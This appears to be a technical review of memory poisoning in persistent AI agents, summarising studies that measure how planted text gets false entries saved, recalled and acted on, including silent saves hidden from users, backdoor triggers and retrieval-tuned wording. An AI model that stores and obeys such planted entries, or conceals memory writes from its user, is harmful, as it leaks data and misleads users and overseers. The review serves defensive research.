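# Defences against memory poisoning in persistent AI agents, and which protections need platform support

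## How an agent's memory works and what it means to poison it

Memory poisoning is an attack on AI agents that carry information from one session into the next. An agent here is a large language model (LLM) connected to software tools, so it can read email, edit files or make payments as well as answer questions. Many agents also keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or the steps that worked the last time a task came up. These notes are the agent's persistent memory, and each one is a memory entry. An attacker who adds a false entry does not need to be present when it takes effect, because the agent loads it with the rest of its notes days or weeks later and acts on it.

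*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning attacks, gives an example in which an email falsely claims that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory that believes the email may leak one invoice. An agent with memory may save the claim as a preference and forward every invoice from then on, even when the email is no longer in its context.

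### One stream of text

A model can only work with what is in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. That text includes the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built the agent), the user's messages, the earlier conversation, and whatever the tools have returned, such as a web page or the body of an email. Each new session starts with a fresh window, so long-running agents need a memory system that condenses old context and keeps part of it for later.

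Instructions and data sit in the context window as a single sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. Developers tag each part with its role. By design, the system prompt outranks the user, and the model should treat a tool's output as information, never as instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models do not follow these tags reliably. They trained classifiers on the internal activity of several models to detect which role a model assigns to a piece of text. The classifiers mostly identified text that sounded like a user's message as a user's message, even where the tag marked it as tool output.

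Indirect prompt injection takes advantage of this. Someone with no access to the agent places text in a web page, email or file, and the model treats it as an instruction although the user never gave it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. The problem resembles SQL injection, where text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because the database engine cannot interpret the input as a command, whatever it contains. An LLM has no equivalent separation between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be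 fully fixed, and advises developers to limit the damage a successful attempt can do. This is an expert's judgement, not a proof, though the results of Ye and colleagues support it.

Memory makes the confusion of roles worse. A sentence from a web page first reaches the model as tool output, which carries the least authority. If the agent saves the sentence and the software pastes saved entries into the next session's system prompt, the sentence comes back with the most authority. The Hermes agent works this way, according to its documentation, Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*. Unless the software recorded where the sentence came from (its provenance), there may be nothing in the new context window to distinguish it from a preference the user stated. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, saw no robust way of tracking provenance in the systems of mid-2026.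 At least one platform has since begun to keep such records. The November 2026 version of *Memory overview*, the documentation for the widely studied personal agent OpenClaw, describes them.

### The store and what goes into it

Dash and colleagues describe a memory system as a triple (S, W, R). S is the persistent store. W, the write function, takes the current context and turns it into a change to the store. R, the recall function, takes a query, typically the user's new request, and returns some subset of the stored entries. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, put the cycle into two lines. They write M for the contents of the store, U for what the user submits (a question plus any attached document) and G for the model's generation of a reply:

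M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The first line describes the session in which the agent reads something and saves part of it. The second describes a later session, in which the model produces its reply y from a new input U′ and the entries that R returns for U′. The attacker's document is in U but not in U′, so it can affect y only through M′.

The union sign is a simplification, because a union only adds entries. Yang and colleagues use a more general form, in which the new memory state is a function of the old state and the full session record. That function may extract, merge, link or rewrite information. A clean entry can therefore pick up poisoned content in a later update, and that content can survive in parts of memory the attacker never targeted.

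Dash and colleagues divide the contents of the store into three kinds. Facts are statements about the user or the surroundings, such as a preference, a company policy or a server address. Records of past tasks describe what the agent did and how it turned out, so that it can repeat a success. Procedures are sets of steps that the agent loads and follows when a matching task appears; Hermes calls them skills. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), the survey on which Dash and colleagues draw, instead sorts memory into factual, experiential and working memory, where working memory is what an agent holds during a single task. Other authors borrow the terms "semantic", "episodic" and "procedural" from psychology.

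Dash and colleagues regard procedures as the most damaging thing to poison, because a procedure directs what the agent does while a fact only informs its reasoning. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes skills, a form of procedure, as files that people can read, version and share between agents and models, which makes a bad one easier to inspect but also easier to spread. Facts can also be stored as instructions. OpenClaw's documentation tells the agent to record user preferences in a file as imperative directives, so a false preference becomes an instruction in the agent's memory.

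### Who writes, and how entries come back

In many designs, the model itself writes to memory by calling a tool. Hermes, for example, gives its model a tool to add, patch and remove entries. The store changes only when the model calls the tool, and Nous Research warns that weaker models often generate a reply confirming a save without having made that call. The reverse, a save that the reply doesn't mention, is more useful to an attacker. From the user's point of view, ChatGPT's "saved memories", the details a user has asked it to keep, work in a similar way.

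With a separate memory manager, the model that talks to the user need not decide to save anything. Mem0, an open-source memory system, runs alongside the assistant, monitors the conversation and selects what to extract from it. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that this consolidation happens asynchronously, after the assistant has taken in the hostile content, so a defence cannot intervene during the conversation. ChatGPT has a similar process. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* distinguishes saved memories from "chat history", the insights ChatGPT gathers from past conversations. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* attributes the gathering to a background process known as "dreaming".

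The remaining route is compaction. When a history grows too long for the context window, the software has a model replace it with a summary, and the agent carries forward only what the summary keeps. Compaction can also prompt ordinary saving. Just before it summarises a conversation, OpenClaw runs a silent turn that reminds the agent to write important context to its files. The user doesn't ask for this and sees no message about it.

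Real products combine these routes. OpenClaw's agent writes notes as it works and saves more before compaction, and a scheduled process, also called dreaming, promotes selected notes into long-term memory. Hermes adds a background review that runs after a turn and may save its own entries. Finding out whether an agent can save a piece of text therefore means checking every process that can write to its memory.

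Recall varies just as much. The simplest method is to load everything at the start of a session. Hermes does this with two small files, capped at 2,200 and 1,375 characters, and the loaded copy doesn't change until the next session. An attacker who gets an entry into one of those files doesn't have to do anything more to have it recalled, because Hermes will load it at the start of each new session for as long as it stays there.

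Larger memory stores don't fit in the context window, so the software loads only some entries. A common method turns each entry and each new request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then scores how similar each entry is to the request, often using the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and loads the few entries with the highest scores. To be loaded, a poisoned entry has to resemble something the user later asks about. This makes the attack harder, but not much harder for an attacker who can guess the topic, since the attacker partly controls the entry's wording.

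The third possibility is that the agent must choose to search its memory. Hermes can search its past conversations this way, and Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a developer feature for the Claude models, is designed so that the model reads memory files on demand. An entry affects the session only if a search returns it.

The way an agent retrieves memory may change between versions of the same product. Dash and colleagues report that the version of OpenClaw they tested in early 2026 retrieved memory only when the agent called its search tool. By November 2026, OpenClaw's documentation described a long-term memory file that loads at the start of each session, with search for the older daily notes. Recall rates measured on the earlier version may therefore not apply to the later one.

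Agents also write to memory and recall from it when no user is present. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes foreground runs, which a user's message starts, from background runs, which a scheduler starts, for example to check an inbox every hour. In a background run, a system-generated prompt replaces the user's message, and the agent may send a notification only if some condition holds. Both kinds of run use the same tools and memory store, so an entry saved during an overnight inbox check is available to the conversation the next morning.

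### The three conditions for a successful attack

Pulipaka and colleagues give three conditions for an attack on memory to succeed. The system must write the attacker's entry to the store and recall it in a later session, and the model must then use it, which means that its reply or action follows the attacker's aim instead of the user's. The attacker has to get the entry written only once, whereas ordinary prompt injection requires placing the hostile text in the context window for each attack.

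The end-to-end rate, the share of attempts that pass all the stages, is a product:

P(end to end) = P(written) × P(recalled | written) × P(used | recalled)

The vertical bar means "given that". In an invented example, an attacker sends a poisoned email to 100 agents, and 60 save the false entry (a write rate of 60%). In the next session, 30 of those 60 load it (a recall rate of 50%), and 12 of those 30 act on it (a use rate of 40%). The end-to-end rate is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12, or 12 agents in 100.

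The 12% figure covers only one later session, but a saved entry can affect several. In the example, a stored entry changes behaviour in a given session with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If sessions were independent, the chance that it did so at least once in ten sessions would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, which would affect about 54 of the original 100 agents. The true figure could be much lower because sessions are not independent: an entry that a search misses today will probably be missed again when a similar request is made tomorrow. Yang and colleagues report both the share of later tasks affected and the share of runs in which at least one later task is affected, and the two can differ widely.

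The formula also requires each rate to be measured on the entries that survived the stage before, and published rates often aren't. Pulipaka and colleagues measured writing on 700 pairs of a document and an attacker's goal. They then measured recall and use on 400 goals drawn from that set for every model, regardless of how many entries it had saved, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved so few of the entries aimed at its actions that there would have been almost nothing to measure at later stages. But the entries a model declines to save may be the ones it would have declined to act on. Multiplying separate averages can then mislead, so they also report coupled end-to-end rates.

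Studies also divide the stages differently. Dash and colleagues combine recall and use into one measure, the share of saved entries that change later behaviour. Zhang and colleagues also require stealth, meaning that the agent's visible reply must not reveal the write, because a user who notices it can undo it. An end-to-end rate from their work therefore uses a stricter definition of success than the formula above.

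### Attackers, and the parties who control each part

Most of the measurements from 2026 concern an outsider who controls only content that the agent reads. Dash and colleagues specify that this attacker cannot read or edit the store, change the system prompt, pose as the user or watch the agent reason. Such an attacker has to get everything past W. The outsider may still know something about how the target works. In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, the attacker sends a single email and gets no feedback, but has first rehearsed on a home-made agent similar to the target.

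An attacker who is an ordinary user of a shared agent has an advantage, because requests to remember something are legitimate in the user's channel. If the agent keeps one memory store for everybody, the attacker's entry may come up in a colleague's session. MINJA, an attack that Dong and colleagues published in 2025, used only queries. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), the agent carries out a malicious plan and then saves it. Dash and colleagues exclude shared stores from their study because they consider them a stronger threat.

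An attacker with direct access to the store, for example through a stolen database password or malware on the machine that holds the files, skips W. The write rate is then 100% by assumption, and checks on what the agent may save don't stop the attack. According to Dash and colleagues, AgentPoison (Chen and colleagues, 2024) assumes this kind of access. Such results show what a poisoned entry can do once stored, but not how often an outsider could get one stored.

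Up to four parties on the defending side share control over S, W and R. The user gives the agent its tasks, decides which documents it opens and controls whatever memory settings the product offers. The deployer configures the agent, for others or for personal use, and picks its tools and permissions. The platform builds and runs the software that writes, stores and recalls entries, so it decides how W and R work and what the store records about each entry. The model maker trains the LLM, which affects how readily the model mistakes a sentence in a document for an instruction.

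One party can hold several of these roles. OpenAI is both model maker and platform for ChatGPT. With Hermes, Nous Research writes the memory software, while the person who installs it also runs, configures and uses it, and may connect it to another company's model. With Anthropic's memory tool, Claude sends requests to create, read, change or delete memory files, and the developer's own application carries them out. The developer is then the platform, so a check that could refuse a save would have to be in the developer's code.

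## How false entries get written

An outsider who controls only an email or a web page cannot write to the memory store directly, so the agent's own software has to save the false entry. Dash and colleagues identify four ways this happens, which they call write channels. The channels differ in what starts the write and in who or what decides the content of the entry. A defence that closes one channel may leave the others open. For example, an agent that has learned to ignore commands in documents can still include a false claim in a summary it saves.

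### The four write channels

The simplest channel is a direct instruction to remember something. The instruction starts the write and supplies the content, which the agent stores without further reasoning. Users rely on this channel when they ask an agent to remember a food allergy. Because models confuse instructions with data, a sentence on a web page may also work as a save command. Dash and colleagues describe two such attacks. In explicit command insertion, the outside content contains the save command itself. In conditional command insertion, the command takes effect only after the user gives a common reply, such as saying "yes" to a question the agent has asked, so the user appears to authorise a change they know nothing about.

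The second channel is a standing policy to save useful things. For example, the system prompt of OpenClaw version 2026.3.38 vaguely told the agent to keep relevant or important information. Under such a policy, anything the agent reads can trigger a write, and the model decides what is relevant enough to include, so the attacker no longer needs a command. Policy-conformant fact injection presents a false claim as ordinary information, such as a line in a network guide that gives a fake login address as the standard one. False precedent insertion supplies a record of a past task that never happened, formatted like the agent's own records, with one step that serves the attacker. Both attacks depend on the policy being vague, since a false claim can look as relevant as a true one. They also benefit from the model's difficulty in telling which source in its context a claim came from.

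A separate memory manager such as Mem0 also applies a standing instruction to whatever passes through the conversation, so it seems to belong under this second channel, though Dash and colleagues did not test one.

The third channel is compaction, which starts when the history nears the limit of the context window or when a session ends. What the summary contains depends on the compaction prompt and on how the model summarises. These prompts usually don't ask the model to treat trusted and untrusted sources differently, so it weighs a stranger's claim the same way as something the user said. Summaries also tend to keep repeated points. In salience-driven compaction poisoning, the attacker repeats a claim across the material, in the same or different words, until the model takes it for an important point. The attacker can also partly influence the timing, because long outside content fills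 the window and can trigger compaction while the claim is still there.

The last channel saves the steps of a finished task as a procedure, called a skill. Of the two agents that Dash and colleagues tested, only Hermes has this channel. Hermes writes a skill when it detects that it has completed a new workflow, recovered from an error or received a correction, and judges the steps worth keeping. If the user asks for the skill, the write counts as a direct instruction instead. In skill-procedure insertion, the attacker gets an extra step into the task, and the agent copies it into the skill. Hermes, as documented in April 2026, did not inspect a new skill before saving it. It also revises skills after using them and treats every step that ran without an error as sound. A harmful step that runs without an error would therefore survive revision, and later steps might come to depend on its output.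 Dash and colleagues infer this from the design and did not follow a poisoned skill through repeated revisions.

The first three channels also share two other weaknesses: all content sits in one context window, and nothing checks what the model decides to save before it is stored. Of the nine weaknesses the paper lists, only two are in the model itself, which confuses instructions with data and fails to keep track of sources. The other seven are in the prompts and surrounding software, which the platform (or in some cases a deployer) can change without waiting for a better model.

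Dash and colleagues also sort the attacks by signal strength. Strong-signal attacks contain commands, conditions or other patterns that a classifier could find in the raw text. Weak-signal attacks read like legitimate content, and the agent saves them because they seem useful. The two categories can overlap. The paper counts the compaction attack as strong-signal, although its appendix includes versions in which the repeated claim blends into the surrounding prose.

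### Write rates on OpenClaw and Hermes

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, to measure how often these attacks succeed. It contains 3,240 attack cases, with 600 for each of five classes and 240 for skill-procedure insertion. In each case, a user gives the agent an everyday task involving files, email, a calendar, Slack messages, web pages, scripts or skills, and the attacker's text is in the content the agent has to process. After the session, a second model compares the memory store with the entry the attacker wanted. The write counts as a success if any stored entry carries the same directive, even in other words. Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with their default prompts and memory settings.

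| Attack class | Write channel | Signal | OpenClaw write rate | Hermes write rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | Direct instruction | Strong | 18.25% | 42.67% |
| Conditional command insertion | Direct instruction | Strong | 67.89% | 76.00% |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | Compaction | Strong | 45.10% | 85.17% |
| Policy-conformant fact injection | Standing policy | Weak | 8.33% | 64.50% |
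| False precedent insertion | Standing policy | Weak | 31.67% | 73.33% |
| Skill-procedure insertion | Task to procedure | Weak | not applicable | 58.33% |
| Average over classes | | | 34.25% | 66.67% |

The two averages cover different sets of attacks, because OpenClaw had no channel for skills. Across the five attack classes both agents faced, the Hermes average is 68.3%, about twice OpenClaw's.

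Since both agents used the same model, the gap has to come from the software and prompts around it. Dash and colleagues attribute it mainly to write policy. Hermes saves more freely, and its memory reaches the compaction threshold of 2,200 characters sooner. The individual rows give some support to this explanation. Policy-conformant facts depend on the standing policy more than any other attack in the table, and their rates differ the most, at 8.33% and 64.50%. Conditional commands don't depend on that policy, and their rates are close. But the experiment compared two whole agents rather than one agent under two policies, so it cannot show how much of the gap would disappear if Hermes adopted a more strictly worded policy.

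Signal strength only partly predicts the write rate. On OpenClaw, strong-signal attacks average about 44% and weak-signal ones 20%, yet explicit commands, the most conspicuous attack, had a lower write rate than false precedents. On Hermes, explicit commands had the lowest rate of the six attacks. One possible reason, which the paper doesn't test, is that models have had the most training to resist plain commands in documents, whereas a conditional command can seem to have the user's agreement.

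Dash and colleagues state two limits. They used a single model, and other models may behave differently. Also, for email, Slack and web browsing, the benchmark placed the attacker's text beside the user's request instead of delivering it through a tool call. The text was in a labelled block, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted external data. A deployed agent may receive no such warning, which could make the true rates higher, but it would also have to find and open the content first, which could make them lower.

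### Who does the writing, and which model

MPBench varied the attack and the agent but not the model. Pulipaka and colleagues varied the model and whether it or a separate manager wrote to memory. They call the attack "sleeper memory poisoning" because the entry stays inactive until a later conversation makes it relevant.

The write test has 700 pairs of a document and an attacker's goal. The documents come from 15 sources, including court decisions, patents, program code, news articles and company earnings calls. In 500 pairs, the attacker wants to change how the assistant behaves in conversation. The false entry might attribute a favourite brand, a political belief or an invented illness to the user. In the other 200, the attacker wants to change later actions, such as where the agent sends finished files. Half of the samples start with genuine entries in memory. A user asks a realistic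 question about the document, and the attack succeeds if the system saves an entry with the meaning the attacker intended.

The attack is a single reusable text that works with any document and any goal. Pulipaka and colleagues found it by automated search. One model proposed wordings and criticised the ones that failed, while another stood in for the victim. They then used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose among the best candidates. None of the six models in the main test was used in the search.

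| Model | Behaviour goals, model writes | Behaviour goals, manager writes | Action goals, model writes | Action goals, manager writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

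Pulipaka and colleagues also tried an older attack, which hides the attacker's goal in a fake customer review, and it succeeded far less often. When the model did the writing, GPT-5.5 saved only 4.2% of the behaviour goals planted this way, compared with 99.8% of those planted with the optimised text. A test that used only the fake review would have made GPT-5.5 look nearly immune.

Action goals were harder to plant than behaviour goals, except in Gemini 3.1 Pro with manager-written memory, where the manager saved slightly more action goals. Models may be more likely to reject entries that direct what an agent does. But the search for the attack text used only behaviour goals, which may explain some of the difference.

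Manager-written memory had the lower rate in every row, but this does not show that a separate manager is a defence. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the assistant, the manager still saved more than four in five of the false entries. The rate also depended heavily on the assistant, even though the manager wrote the entries. This may be because the manager reads the whole exchange and is less likely to save a planted claim if the assistant's reply ignores or rejects it.

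The surrounding software also affected what the models saved. Pulipaka and colleagues imitated each provider's way of presenting documents, memories and tools, and swapped these set-ups between models. GPT-5.5 saved nearly everything under the GPT-style set-up and noticeably less under those modelled on Claude and Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed comparatively resistant to action goals even in more permissive set-ups, which suggests that part of its resistance comes from training. The imitations are imperfect because some rely on leaked or reconstructed system prompts.

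The team also took some attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory and tried them by hand on the providers' public websites. ChatGPT running GPT-5.4 saved the false entry in 24 of 25 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also in 24, and Kimi K2.6 in 22. Claude's figure looks out of line with the table because the team tested only attacks that had already worked. The results confirm that successful attacks carry over to real products, but they don't estimate how often a new attack would work there.

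### One email and a silent save

In the sleeper study, a user attaches or links a document and asks about it. Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker who sends one email and waits for the agent to process the inbox. Their attack, MemGhost, succeeds end to end only if the agent saves the false memory, does not mention the save in its visible reply, and acts on the memory in a later session.

They tested it on their own benchmark, WhisperBench. A real mail server delivers the attacker's email among harmless ones, and the agent has to list and open the messages with its ordinary mail tool. The false memories are facts or preferences that could lead to physical harm, financial loss, misinformation, security breaches or disrupted work. After the email session, a new session begins with a natural request to which the false memory should be relevant.

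Zhang and colleagues built a lightweight practice agent with files, an inbox and a memory, and used it to train a small attacker model of about four billion parameters. During training, a judge model scored each email on whether the practice agent adopted the false memory and whether its reply avoided mentioning it. The trained attacker model writes one email to plant a given false memory, with no further search. End-to-end success on the practice agent had a correlation of 0.84 with success on the real agents. Withholding feedback from attackers is therefore little protection if they can build a similar agent themselves.

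WhisperBench has 108 cases, 52 of which were used for training. The rates below come from the 56 held-out cases, so each case counts for 1.8 percentage points. The two Claude models ran in an agent the team built with Anthropic's Claude Code software kit, and the other models ran in OpenClaw.

| Model | Background: saved | Background: end to end | Foreground: saved | Foreground: end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
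| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 87.5% | 94.6% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 71.4% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 21.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.4% | 75.0% | 96.4% | 42.9% |

With GPT-5.4, the attack worked end to end in 49 of the 56 cases when a scheduler had started the inbox check and in 42 when the user had asked for it. The agent saved the entry about equally often in both, but the save was more often hidden in background runs because they need not produce a message, while a foreground run has to end in a reply. The effect was extreme with MiniMax-M2.5, which saved almost every false memory in foreground runs but tended to include its reasoning in the visible reply, exposing most of the attacks. Zhang and colleagues point out that training agents to work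 quietly and report briefly also makes hidden saves harder to notice.

The emails worked on software the attacker model had not practised on. With GPT-5.4 in background runs, the end-to-end success rate was 80.4% on NanoClaw, a smaller relative of OpenClaw, and 82.1% on Hermes. It was 85.7% on OpenClaw after the team replaced its memory files with a Mem0 database.

The headline rates, including the 87.5%, cover only false memories already known to work on an OpenClaw agent running GPT-5.4. Zhang and colleagues placed the false memory from each of 200 candidate cases directly into that agent's store, and kept the 108 cases in which it changed the agent's behaviour. An attacker who didn't screen false memories this way would presumably do worse, since nearly half of the candidates failed the check.

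The preprint is also unfinished. The first sentence of its limitations section breaks off at a placeholder, "we do not xxx", and a passage on a user who questions the agent confuses two of the success measures. Neither error affects the main results table, but the figures warrant less confidence than a finished paper's until someone repeats the experiment.

### Why Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks resistant in one study and not in the other

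Pulipaka and colleagues found Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most robust of their six models, while Zhang and colleagues report 71.4% end-to-end success against it in background runs. Comparing rates of the same kind removes much of the contradiction. The low rates in the sleeper study, between 5.5% and 13.6%, all come from action goals or from manager-written memory. For behaviour goals that the model saved, the rate was 64.2%. In MemGhost the model also did the writing, and the targets were false facts and preferences, though some concerned security and so resembled action goals. Its write rates for Sonnet 4.6 were 73.2% in background runs and 51.8% in foreground runs, on either side of the sleeper study's 64.2%.

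The attacks also differed. The sleeper study used one fixed text for every document and goal, whereas MemGhost wrote a new email for each false memory. Zhang and colleagues also ran seven other attacks on the same Claude agent, five handcrafted and two based on automated search, and all seven scored 0% on Sonnet 4.6. The agent was therefore not easy to attack, and MemGhost's strength must account for a good deal of the result.

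The software around the model also differed between the studies. Zhang and colleagues built their own agent, while Pulipaka and colleagues used an imitation of Anthropic's assistant. The swapping experiment showed that such differences can change the write rate considerably. Neither team ran the other's attack, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed. Someone choosing a model for an agent can reasonably expect Sonnet 4.6 to save fewer false entries than the other models in these two studies, but 6.5% is not a reliable estimate of the rate in their own set-up.

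### Attacks through ordinary conversation

The attacker can also be one of the agent's users. Poisoning memory through normal use goes back to MINJA, a query-only attack that Dong and colleagues described in 2025. The attacker's queries contain extra reasoning steps that lead from a harmless question to a wrong answer, and the agent stores the exchange as an example of how to proceed. The attacker shortens the added text over successive queries, until the stored records look like ordinary questions with faulty reasoning. When somebody later asks a similar question, the agent retrieves the record and follows it.

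MINJA needs an agent that stores conversations more or less whole. Many current systems instead extract a few facts, reword them and discard the rest. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested MINJA on three such systems, A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0, in agents for personal, medical and financial questions. Each agent already had 2,000 genuine entries in memory. On Mem0, MINJA's write rate was 17% for the personal and medical agents and 53% for the financial one. On LangMem, the rate varied more, at 27%, 78% and 98% respectively. Extraction often split MINJA's chain of reasoning into separate entries or dropped parts of it.

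Selective memory still does little to keep out false information that is stated plainly. Wang and colleagues also tried stating it this way, with no special technique, and the three systems stored it in 87% to 100% of attempts. Selection removes what seems irrelevant or badly formed, so it doesn't filter out a false statement that is clear and seems relevant.

Selection does disrupt a backdoor, which is an entry meant to stay unretrieved until a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in a later request. A backdoor works only if the trigger and the false information end up in the same entry. Extraction tends to discard the trigger as noise, store it separately or reword it. Wang and colleagues designed their attack, also called MemPoison, to avoid these three failures. It joins the trigger and the false information in one statement that makes no sense without both, and it makes the trigger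 resemble a proper name, which a model that rewords text will usually leave alone. A third element makes the entry easy to retrieve when the trigger appears and unlikely to be retrieved otherwise. The write rate was between 91% and 100% on all three systems. When the researchers removed the joining statement, the rate on Mem0 for the personal agent fell from 98% to 50%.

These figures don't directly apply to an outsider who sends an email, because in the experiments the attacker spoke to the agent as a user. Wang and colleagues argue that the attack could also arrive through web pages or shared documents, but they didn't test that route in their main experiments. The setting they tested fits a workplace assistant with shared memory.

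In their final trial, Wang and colleagues presented a harmful medical recommendation to Hermes as the user's own preference. Hermes stored it every time when running on Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5 or GPT-4o, in 83% of attempts with GPT-5.4, and in 20% with Claude Opus 4.6. Yet the write rate was 92% in an earlier test where a separate pipeline wrote the memories and Claude Opus 4.6 only answered questions. They conclude that safety training helps more when the model decides what to store than when it answers from memories already stored.

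The sleeper study found the opposite pattern for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a lower rate when a manager wrote the entries. The two results are not directly comparable because the attacks and the saved content differed, but the model's place in the process may explain part of the reversal. In the sleeper study, the manager read Sonnet's reply before deciding what to save, so Sonnet's caution could still influence the entry. In the pipeline test by Wang and colleagues, Claude only answered from entries that the memory system had already written, so its caution could not keep false entries out of the store.

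## How a stored entry is recalled and changes later behaviour

An attack can still fail after a false entry is stored if the agent does not recall the entry or does not act on it. The attacker takes no part in the later session, but has already chosen the entry's subject and influenced its wording, and both affect whether the attack succeeds.

### Why the wording of an entry affects recall

Systems that search memory by meaning usually score each entry by the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the request. For a request q and an entry m with embeddings e(q) and e(m), the similarity is:

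sim(q, m) = e(q) · e(m) / (‖e(q)‖ × ‖e(m)‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists position by position and adds the results. The bottom line divides that sum by the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows in space, so only their directions affect the score. Texts with similar meanings score close to 1, and unrelated texts score much lower.

In an invented example with two numbers per text, a request has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), one entry has (0.6, 0.8) and another has (0, 1). All three have length 1, so the similarity between the request and an entry is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. It is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for the first entry and 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 for the second. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

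If the software loads a fixed number of top-scoring entries and sets no minimum score, it can load an entry that is irrelevant to the request, as long as that entry scores higher than most of the others.

An attacker can raise the score by wording the entry like the questions the user will probably ask. Pulipaka and colleagues automated this step. For each of the attacker's goals they drew up a set of likely questions q₁ to qₙ, and then searched for the rewording m that gave the highest average similarity:

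maximise (1/n) × [sim(q₁, m) + … + sim(qₙ, m)]

One model proposed up to 100 rewordings over five rounds, with feedback on which had scored best, and another rejected any that changed the meaning. The best-scoring versions were often longer than the originals, with near-synonyms for the main words, and some read more like a user's request than a stored fact. The search uses an average score because the attacker can guess the subject of a future question but not its exact words. The search doesn't require access to the victim's memory. But models usually paraphrase what they save, so some of the tuned wording may not be stored.

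None of this matters in a system such as Hermes, which loads its memory files whatever the user asks about.

### Recall on related and unrelated requests

Pulipaka and colleagues tested recall in new sessions, with the attacker's document gone and the false entry stored among genuine ones. Half of the requests were on the same topic as the false entry. The researchers compared similarity search with a manager model, GPT-OSS-20B, which read all the stored entries and picked those useful for the request. The ranges below cover the six models from the write test.

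| Recall method | Behaviour goals, related request | Behaviour goals, unrelated request | Action goals, related request | Action goals, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager model selects entries | 90–95% | 3–8% | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Similarity search, top 15 | 97–99% | 34–44% | 100% | 99% |
| Similarity search, top 5 | 90–92% | 3–6% | 100% | 98–99% |

On related requests, every method loaded at least 90% of the false entries. A recall system is meant to find entries on the topic of the request, including false ones.

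The methods differ on unrelated requests. For similarity search, each store held 40 to 60 entries, so a random entry would be among the loaded entries 25% to 38% of the time when 15 were loaded, and 8% to 13% of the time when five were. False entries about behaviour came up at about the chance rate or slightly above it with 15 loaded, and below it with five. Loading fewer entries therefore protected against recall in the wrong context.

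Similarity search loaded entries aimed at an agent's actions nearly every time, so it gave no protection against them. Pulipaka and colleagues say this happens because requests to an agent are close in meaning to stored instructions about how to carry out work. The test's design may have increased the effect. Its unrelated requests were tasks from other test cases, so they still asked an agent to produce or process something. Its genuine entries were user memories from an existing benchmark, whereas in a busy workplace agent's store, a false instruction would compete with many genuine instructions.

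### What the model does with a recalled entry

Pulipaka and colleagues measured the use rate with the false entry already available to the model. The 89% figure therefore applies only when the entry has been recalled, and does not mean that 89% of attacks succeed.

| Model | Behaviour goals, related | Behaviour goals, unrelated | Action goals, related | Action goals, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
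| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 0% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54% | 0% | 79% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 2% | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 5% | 89% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78% | 5% | 82% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85% | 6% | 80% | 11% |

For behaviour goals, the model had a conversation of three to six turns with a simulated user, and a judge model rated how far the false entry had influenced the replies. Any detectable influence counted as use, though in 63% to 84% of the positive cases, depending on the model, the judge found that the entry had materially shaped the answer. For action goals, the agent worked in a simulated OpenClaw workspace, and carrying out or attempting the attacker's action counted as use.

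Topic mattered more than the choice of model. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this to what they call contextual assimilation, in which the model mistakes the false entry for helpful background. If a stored note falsely records that the user has a medical condition, a model that adapts its dietary advice is using memory as intended, and its answer can look normal. The same note is barely relevant to a request for help with a spreadsheet.

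No model did best on both kinds of goal. GPT-5.4 was the least affected in related conversations but acted on 83% of the related action entries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved few action entries in the write test but acted on 60% of those placed in its memory. Some of these entries used another model's wording, because Sonnet had refused to save more than four in ten of the action goals when the researchers asked it directly. Its caution about saving entries therefore carried over only partly to acting on entries already in its memory.

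Among entries with action goals, those meant to leak data were the hardest to plant in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but once in memory they were the type every model acted on most often. A leak can look like an ordinary workflow step, such as uploading a finished file to an archive.

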